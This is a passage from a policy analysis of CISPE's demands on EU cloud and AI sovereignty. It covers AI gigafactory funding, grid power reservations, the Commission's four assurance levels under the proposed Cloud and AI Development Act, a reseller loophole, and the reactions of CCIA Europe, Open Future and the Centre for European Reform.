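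CISPE also wants a ban on "forced bundling" of proprietary AI tools and software suites with cloud infrastructure. For example, a company could sell a popular AI assistant only to organisations that also rent its servers. Customers who wanted the assistant would have to move their other systems too, and a European provider could lose those customers even if its servers were cheaper and just as good.

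The Data Act already forbids providers from obstructing customers who want to separate infrastructure from other cloud services, where this is technically feasible. CISPE's proposal would apply earlier, when the customer first buys, and it asks the Commission for enforceable guidance. Deciding what counts as forced is difficult, because some AI tools work better on the infrastructure their makers designed for them, and many customers like to buy everything together. A steep discount for taking both products could have much the same effect as a contractual condition, and CISPE does not explain whether its ban would cover such discounts.

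### The AI gigafactories

The EU's largest plan for AI compute is a set of gigafactories, centres big enough to train the most advanced models. The Commission announced €20 billion for them in February 2025. By the time it opened bidding in July 2026, the plan had grown to as many as seven sites and about €30 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the larger number of sites to strong interest in an earlier round.

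Each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and roughly four times the power of the largest data centres now running in the EU. Together, the seven would more than double the EU's AI compute. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will provide the other €20 billion.

Much of the public money is still uncertain. Open Future reports that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027. The EU will promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, worth up to 17% of the cost of its computing infrastructure, but will not pay for construction. The companies that build the gigafactories must therefore raise the money themselves, with the promised purchases as partial security.

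CISPE's manifesto calls for at least a third of EU funding for AI infrastructure to go to distributed facilities for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. These would include "edge" sites, small facilities close to users. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, needs inference every day but may never train a large model. The demand would affect how the EU funds gigafactories, though the manifesto does not mention them by name.

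If a third of the original €20 billion was public money, or about €6.7 billion, a third of that for inference would be about €2.2 billion. A third of the €10 billion in public money now planned would be €3.3 billion, about as much as US cloud providers invest in Europe every month, according to Synergy's figures. If the EU and participating states provide only the €2 billion minimum they must commit for the first phase, inference would get less than €0.7 billion.

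CISPE justifies the one-third share by predicting that most real-world AI applications will run on distributed infrastructure by 2030, but its manifesto gives no evidence for this. Its members would benefit, since a small provider can run a regional inference site but could hardly finance a gigafactory, which the Commission expects to cost at least €4–5 billion. However, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose* (2025), a study of possible demand for the gigafactories, notes that large clusters of AI chips can run heavy inference as well as train models. A better argument for small sites is that some users need fast responses or want to keep data nearby.

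Independent researchers share CISPE's doubts about putting so much into a few giant centres. In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) ask whether the sites will become "sanctuaries of innovation" or "cathedrals in the desert", and examine their locations, architecture and the kind of AI they are likely to run. Open Future argues that the EU is betting that European companies and researchers will need this type of infrastructure, and is steering AI development towards it by building it first.

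The tender suggests that European demand may be too small at first. Bidders may sign up hyperscalers as anchor customers, and the services those companies run on the site may be exempt from the general sovereignty conditions. Bidders who rely on a few large customers must have a plan with deadlines for finding others. Even so, a gigafactory built to reduce dependence on AWS or Microsoft could spend its first years renting computing power to them. This gives CISPE a stronger reason to worry about the gigafactory plan than the balance between training and inference does, and reserving a third of the money for inference would not solve the problem.

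### Electricity

A new data centre also needs a connection to the electricity grid. Companies can reserve power before they are ready to use it, and CISPE accuses dominant providers of keeping competitors out by hoarding reservations. Its "use-it-or-share-it" rule would apply to data-centre and AI projects that reserve more than 100 megawatts (MW). Companies would have to disclose these reservations publicly and use the power within 12 to 18 months. After 18 months, they would lose part of any unused power.

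CISPE also wants member states and grid operators to publish registers showing how much power each provider has reserved and how much it uses, with an annual audit by the Commission. The manifesto contains no figures on hoarding, so it is hard to know how serious the problem is. The registers would provide that evidence, so it would make sense to introduce them before the deadlines.

The deadlines could also affect projects that aren't hoarding power, because construction, permits and chip deliveries can all take longer than planned. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would almost certainly need more than 100 MW once cooling is included, so one of the EU's own flagship projects could lose power under the rule if it ran late.

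CISPE would go further by giving European-owned providers priority for up to 25% of the power reserved for digital infrastructure in each country, or up to 500 MW where 2,000 MW is reserved. This priority, like the preference for European suppliers in CISPE's 2025 principles, is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's assurance that it does not promote "protectionist measures that would reduce choice for customers". It might also fail to achieve its purpose unless the rules covered tenants, because a European data-centre operator could obtain the power and then lease the space to a hyperscaler.

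### American chips in European data centres

The most obvious objection to all these plans is that European-owned data centres would still run on American chips, mostly Nvidia's. Stan makes this point about the gigafactories, and it applies equally to the smaller inference sites CISPE prefers. CISPE (2026) argued in a letter to the Commission that sovereignty criteria should reflect "ownership of technology" as well as control of the provider. No European cloud company could meet a strict version of that test for its AI chips.

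European ownership would still remove some of the risk. The US government can order a US provider to hand over data or suspend a service, with immediate effects for customers such as a European hospital. If the United States stopped exporting AI chips, those already installed in a European data centre would normally keep working, although the provider could not expand and would eventually struggle to replace them. That would give Europe time to respond, but the US government would keep considerable leverage over Europe's efforts to build more AI compute.

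One of CISPE's proposals could increase purchases from foreign chipmakers in the short term. CISPE wants public funding to help providers replace hardware sooner, so that they get more computing out of the same electricity and land. This is sensible energy policy, but much of the money would go abroad until Europe makes competitive AI chips.

European providers also depend on the world market for memory chips, where their largest competitors are among the biggest buyers. InfoQ (2026) reported that OVHcloud expected to go from three times cheaper than its competitors to twice as cheap if they did not raise their prices. Component prices could stay high through 2028, beyond the planning horizon of most current European migration programmes. Public bodies that planned to leave a US provider partly to save money may save less than they budgeted for.

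## What did CISPE want from the Cloud and AI Development Act, and what did it get?

CISPE mainly wanted CADA to define sovereignty by who controls the provider and to set procurement rules that steer public money towards European providers. The European Commission's bill of 3 June 2026 largely adopts that definition at its two highest levels of protection, but includes little of what CISPE wanted on procurement.

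### The consultation and CISPE's demands

The European Commission consulted the public from 9 April to 3 July 2025 on dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers, obstacles to building data centres, problems in public procurement and the meaning of "sovereign cloud". At the time, it planned to propose a law in late 2025 or early 2026, according to its *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025). Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) records 436 responses, 243 to a questionnaire and 193 to an open call for position papers.

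Companies' positions depended largely on where they came from. Several European companies wanted enforceable criteria on European ownership and immunity from foreign law, and many wanted "Buy EU" rules in public tenders. Providers from outside the EU preferred criteria based on technical safeguards and warned against protectionism. In the questionnaire, 77% of public authorities (ten of only 13 that answered) supported a criterion on sovereignty and resilience, compared with 45% of companies and 23% of business associations and trade unions.

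The Commission's summary groups responses by type of respondent, so it does not show whether CISPE submitted its own response. CISPE published its manifesto on 4 July, the day after the consultation closed. Under the manifesto's proposals, a public body that chose a non-European provider would have to prove in writing that no equivalent European service existed or that the European services could not meet its core needs. The Commission would audit and publish these justifications.

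CISPE also wanted buyers to accept "functional adequacy" in place of "feature parity", so that a town that needs only storage and a website could not reject a European provider for lacking the hundreds of other services AWS sells. This would reinforce the first demand by removing one reason for buying American. The third demand was for "sovereign cloud credits" that start-ups, small companies and researchers could spend on European cloud services. The hyperscalers already win customers with similar credits.

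CISPE raised procurement again on 17 March 2026 in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, before a round table with her that day. CISPE's *Joint Call for a Sovereign and Resilient European Cloud Policy* (2026) lists 25 signatories. Most run European cloud companies, but the heads of the software company Nextcloud, a Dutch trade association and CISPE also signed.

The letter set out five principles. Sovereignty should depend on control, and not just on EU presence or a cybersecurity certificate. Where no sovereign service exists, customers should at least keep control of their data and systems if a foreign government interferes. For sensitive data and workloads, the EU should reserve a share of procurement for European providers. Cloud policy should promote competition and prevent bundling of AI with cloud services. Public investment should favour European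 suppliers, including makers of chips and memory.

As a fallback from reserved shares, the signatories proposed "Buy European - or Ensure Resilience - or Explain". This is softer than the manifesto because, read literally, it would let a ministry choose a foreign-controlled service with good safeguards without first proving that no European service would do. CISPE's accompanying press release, *Put Cloud Sovereignty, Resilience, and Fair Competition at the Heart of CADA* (2026), left out the restriction to sensitive data, so the demand for reserved shares looked broader than it was.

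### The four assurance levels

The bill came a few months late. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments before the Commission proposes a law, had given the first version a negative opinion. According to the European Commission, the board found that the draft did not clearly define "sovereign" solutions and that its benefit-cost ratios were implausible. The board approved a revised version on 8 May 2026 but asked for further improvements.

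The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set conditions for four "Union assurance levels". At Level 1, a provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure and customers' data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. It may use technical support from outside the EU if it keeps control of those operations. A US company could meet these conditions through a European subsidiary.

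Level 2 also admits foreign-controlled providers, but they must show that they have prevented foreign governments from accessing data, disrupting the service or imposing their own sanctions through it. Staff, support and subcontractors must be in the EU. The provider must list its software components, arrange source-code audits of security-relevant foreign software, and have a plan for replacing that software if a foreign government restricts it.

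Level 3 excludes providers under foreign control and requires staff to be EU citizens. The Commission can make an exception for companies from countries it recognises as trustworthy. Such a country must, among other things, open its own market to EU cloud services and have no power to make a provider cut off service. Level 4 allows no such exception. It also requires that no foreign company or government have effective control over the design, maintenance and development of the software. The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so American chips would not disqualify a service.

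The exception at Level 3 matters to CISPE's members. Hyve is British and Infomaniak is Swiss, and the chief executives of both signed the March letter. Companies under British or Swiss control can reach Level 3 only if the Commission recognises their countries, and they cannot reach Level 4 in any case.

A provider assesses itself for Level 1. For the higher levels it must pay for an independent audit, which an auditor then reviews every year. Under the European Commission's proposal, the auditor may not have sold the provider related services in the previous 12 months. The authority in the provider's home country examines the evidence, and authorities elsewhere in the EU then have 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission can decide. A public register lists the services that pass.

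### When a public body must buy at a given level

Member states would have to assess the risks of their public-sector cloud use within a year after the law enters into force, and every two years after that. They would identify activities that help preserve "public order" in fields such as defence, justice, energy and health, and assign each one Level 2, 3 or 4. For example, public hospitals could still buy a US-controlled service for patient records if their state assigned those records Level 2, but not if it assigned them Level 3. Everything outside the public-order category would need only Level 1.

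A body that had to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so. It could also depart from the rules if no recognised service was suitable, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more.

In its modelling, the European Commission assumes that 1% of cloud applications at about 6,400 essential organisations would need Level 4, 9% would need Level 3 and another 20% would need Level 2. Foreign-controlled providers could still serve 90% of applications, including those at Level 2. Moving all the applications that need Levels 2 to 4 would cost €86.3 billion on the central estimate. The Commission regards that as a maximum and considers it more plausible that about 6% of applications would move over three years. These would be all of the applications at Level 4 and roughly half of those at Level 3, with none moving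 because of Level 2.

The table compares the bill with CISPE's main demands.

| CISPE's demand | The Commission's bill |
|---|---|
| Define sovereignty by control | Yes at Levels 3 and 4; no at Levels 1 and 2 |
| Ensure resilience where no sovereign service exists | Partly, through the safeguards at Level 2 |
| Reserve a share of sensitive contracts for European providers | No fixed share, but Levels 3 and 4 largely have this effect |
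| Justify buying non-European | Only if the service lacks the required level |
| Accept functional adequacy | No general rule, but buyers may not narrow a tender artificially to claim an exception |
| Offer sovereign cloud credits | No |

Two other provisions come close to what CISPE wanted. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, buyers would have to award points for contributing to a European cloud and AI ecosystem, for example by using European software or hardware, but these points could not decide who won the contract. Member states would also aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. This is a target rather than a reserved share, and the companies would not have to be European-owned.

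### CISPE's verdict

The day after the announcement, CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) praised the definitions at "Level 3 and above" and said they matched CISPE's own framework. Its main complaint was that a public authority would not even have to check whether a European service existed before buying a foreign-controlled one, which is correct for activities at Levels 1 and 2. CISPE, which had asked for much more in March, called the missing requirement "a duty to look" and distinguished it from a duty to prefer European services, which might count as a trade barrier.

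CISPE also objected to anyone calling Levels 1 and 2 "sovereign", and claimed that almost any vendor could meet them. The annex uses only the word "assurance", but the levels belong to a "cloud computing sovereignty framework", so a company could easily advertise Level 1 as proof of sovereignty. The claim about vendors is roughly true of Level 1 but understates what Level 2 requires. Like Level 2, CISPE's own Resilient badge accepts foreign-controlled services with strong safeguards, so its disagreement with the Commission over Level 2 is mostly about the name.

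Some of CISPE's other criticisms are weaker. It found it unclear whether auditors would examine companies or services. The bill refers to recognising "providers", but it would require auditors to assess "the audited service", and the register lists services. CISPE also asked for other countries to be able to challenge a recognition, which the bill would already allow during the 60-day review, though competing companies would not have that right. CISPE is right that the bill would not require providers to publish detailed audit results.

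### The reseller loophole

CISPE's most serious charge is that a foreign-controlled service could pass as sovereign if a European company resold it. For example, a ministry that needs Level 3 might sign a contract with a European provider that meets every ownership test but rents the servers from a US-controlled company. The Level 3 conditions extend to subcontractors, so renting from that company ought to disqualify the service.

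But at Levels 3 and 4, the European Commission defines a subcontractor as a company that has a direct contract with the provider, contributes to the service and may need access to classified or sensitive information. If the European provider encrypts the ministry's data and keeps the keys, the American company arguably needs no such access. The ban on foreign control would then not apply to it, even though it could still switch off the servers.

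CISPE said that the loophole also affects Level 2. The Level 2 definition of a subcontractor does not mention sensitive information, so the American company in this example would count as one and would need the Level 2 safeguards. But if a second European company stood between the provider and the American company, the American company would have no direct contract with the provider and would fall outside the definition at every level. CISPE may mean this arrangement when it refers to an "aggregator which holds the direct contract", in which case it is right about Level 2 too.

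Other parts of the annex narrow the loophole. Auditors should look for evidence that an outside company failing the conditions cannot access customers' data or make it unavailable. A company running the servers could hardly pass that test, but the list of evidence is only "indicative". Level 4 also forbids foreign control of the software, which would rule out most American cloud platforms, so the loophole is most dangerous at Level 3, which CISPE praised. Legislators could close it by covering every company in the supply chain whose failure or withdrawal would stop the service.

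### The warning of 1 July

Four weeks later CISPE sounded much more pessimistic. It warned that the act would have the opposite of its intended effect, because most independent providers cannot meet the conditions for sovereignty (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). The Commission replied that sovereignty depended on whether the technology in a service was designed, developed and manufactured in Europe, not on the provider's nationality.

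The warning doesn't contradict CISPE's praise for Level 3, because a test can measure the right thing and still be too expensive for small companies. For example, a small European provider that runs Windows Server cannot have the source code audited unless Microsoft, which owns it, cooperates. The audits are required from Level 2 up, so Microsoft might find Level 2 easier to reach than many of CISPE's members would. If too few European companies reached Level 3, ministries could use the exception for missing suppliers and buy from anyone.

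The warning is harder to reconcile with CISPE's claim that Level 3 matches its own framework. If most independent providers cannot meet Level 3, either most of them cannot earn CISPE's Sovereign badge or the badge is easier to get than Level 3.

The Commission's reply describes the extra points for European technology fairly well, but not Level 3, which excludes companies because of who controls them, however much European technology they use. In March, CISPE demanded a test of technology ownership, which could, if strictly applied, also hurt members that depend on American software.

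### Too closed or too open?

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies including Amazon and Google, criticized the bill from the opposite position. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), it called the bill protectionist and predicted that each of the 27 member states would shut out trusted foreign providers in its own way. It wanted technical security criteria instead of rules based on origin. It also objected that the Commission could extend some obligations to private companies, such as banks and energy firms, without a full legislative procedure.

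CCIA Europe has a point about Levels 3 and 4, where an American company would fail on control even if its security were better than a European rival's. But technical criteria cannot fully address the worry that a government could order its own companies to stop a service. CCIA Europe also ignores Levels 1 and 2 when it claims that no international provider could satisfy the framework. Those levels would cover about 90% of the applications in the Commission's model.

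Zuzanna Warso of Open Future and Kristina Irion argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the bill is too weak and more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. They mainly object to the "public order" threshold, which would leave about 70% of public-sector activities at Level 1 without the fuller risk assessment. They fear that the levels could become a ceiling, which might prevent a city from demanding stronger protection for an ordinary service. They also criticise the exclusion of hardware, and want public bodies to use several providers by default and to choose open-source software first.

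The Commission's figures support Warso and Irion more than CCIA Europe. If only 6% of applications move, most public bodies will keep their current providers. CISPE shares this worry, but requiring buyers to look at European services, as it proposes, would help only modestly, since a buyer could look at one and still choose AWS.

The two sides also disagree about which countries could qualify for the Level 3 exception. CCIA Europe argues that no major technology-producing country meets the criteria. Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, published by the Centre for European Reform, expects the trusted countries to include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and probably the United States. Under the bill's wording, the United States should fail because of the CLOUD Act and US sanctions law. But the Commission would decide, and Warso and Irion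 worry that it would face geopolitical pressure. Recognising the United States would remove most of what CISPE gained at Level 3.

Meyers thinks the bill leaves open the larger question of whether the EU wants to become safer or richer. The bill concentrates on two risks, foreign access to data and a foreign "kill switch". He considers the second risk real, and points out that the US government had just stopped the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its most advanced models. But protecting a small share of public cloud contracts would leave most of the economy exposed, and it is unclear how the rules would apply to AI.

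The bill would also do little to make European providers competitive. Meyers compares the Commission's €180 million sovereign cloud tender with agreements worth at least €10.8 billion between member states and the US cloud companies. Governments might also favour national providers, which would stop any European company from growing large enough to compete. He suggests that a law meant to build up the industry would either adopt an open "buy European" policy or invest in technologies where Europe is already strong. CISPE would welcome the open policy, but Meyers warns that it could leave customers with worse or more expensive services.

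### Parliament and Council

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can still amend the bill. Parliament presented a report on it in November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Members of Parliament said the act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its technology industry grow, as Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported. Helping the industry grow is closer to CISPE's aims than to the Commission's emphasis on risk. Creating a duty to look for European services or closing the reseller loophole would still require specific amendments.

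CISPE may find the Council harder to persuade. Twelve governments opposed sovereignty requirements in the EU's cloud certification scheme in 2023, and Levels 3 and 4 revive the most controversial of those requirements. Those governments could seek a wider exception for trusted countries, or more freedom to assign Level 2 where the Commission would prefer Level 3. With either change, CISPE's members would lose some of the contracts that the present text would close to US providers.

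The three institutions have agreed to finish negotiations by the end of 2027, and the European Commission expects the measures to take effect in early 2029. A ministry that has to leave a US provider would have up to 12 months to migrate, so it might not leave until 2030.
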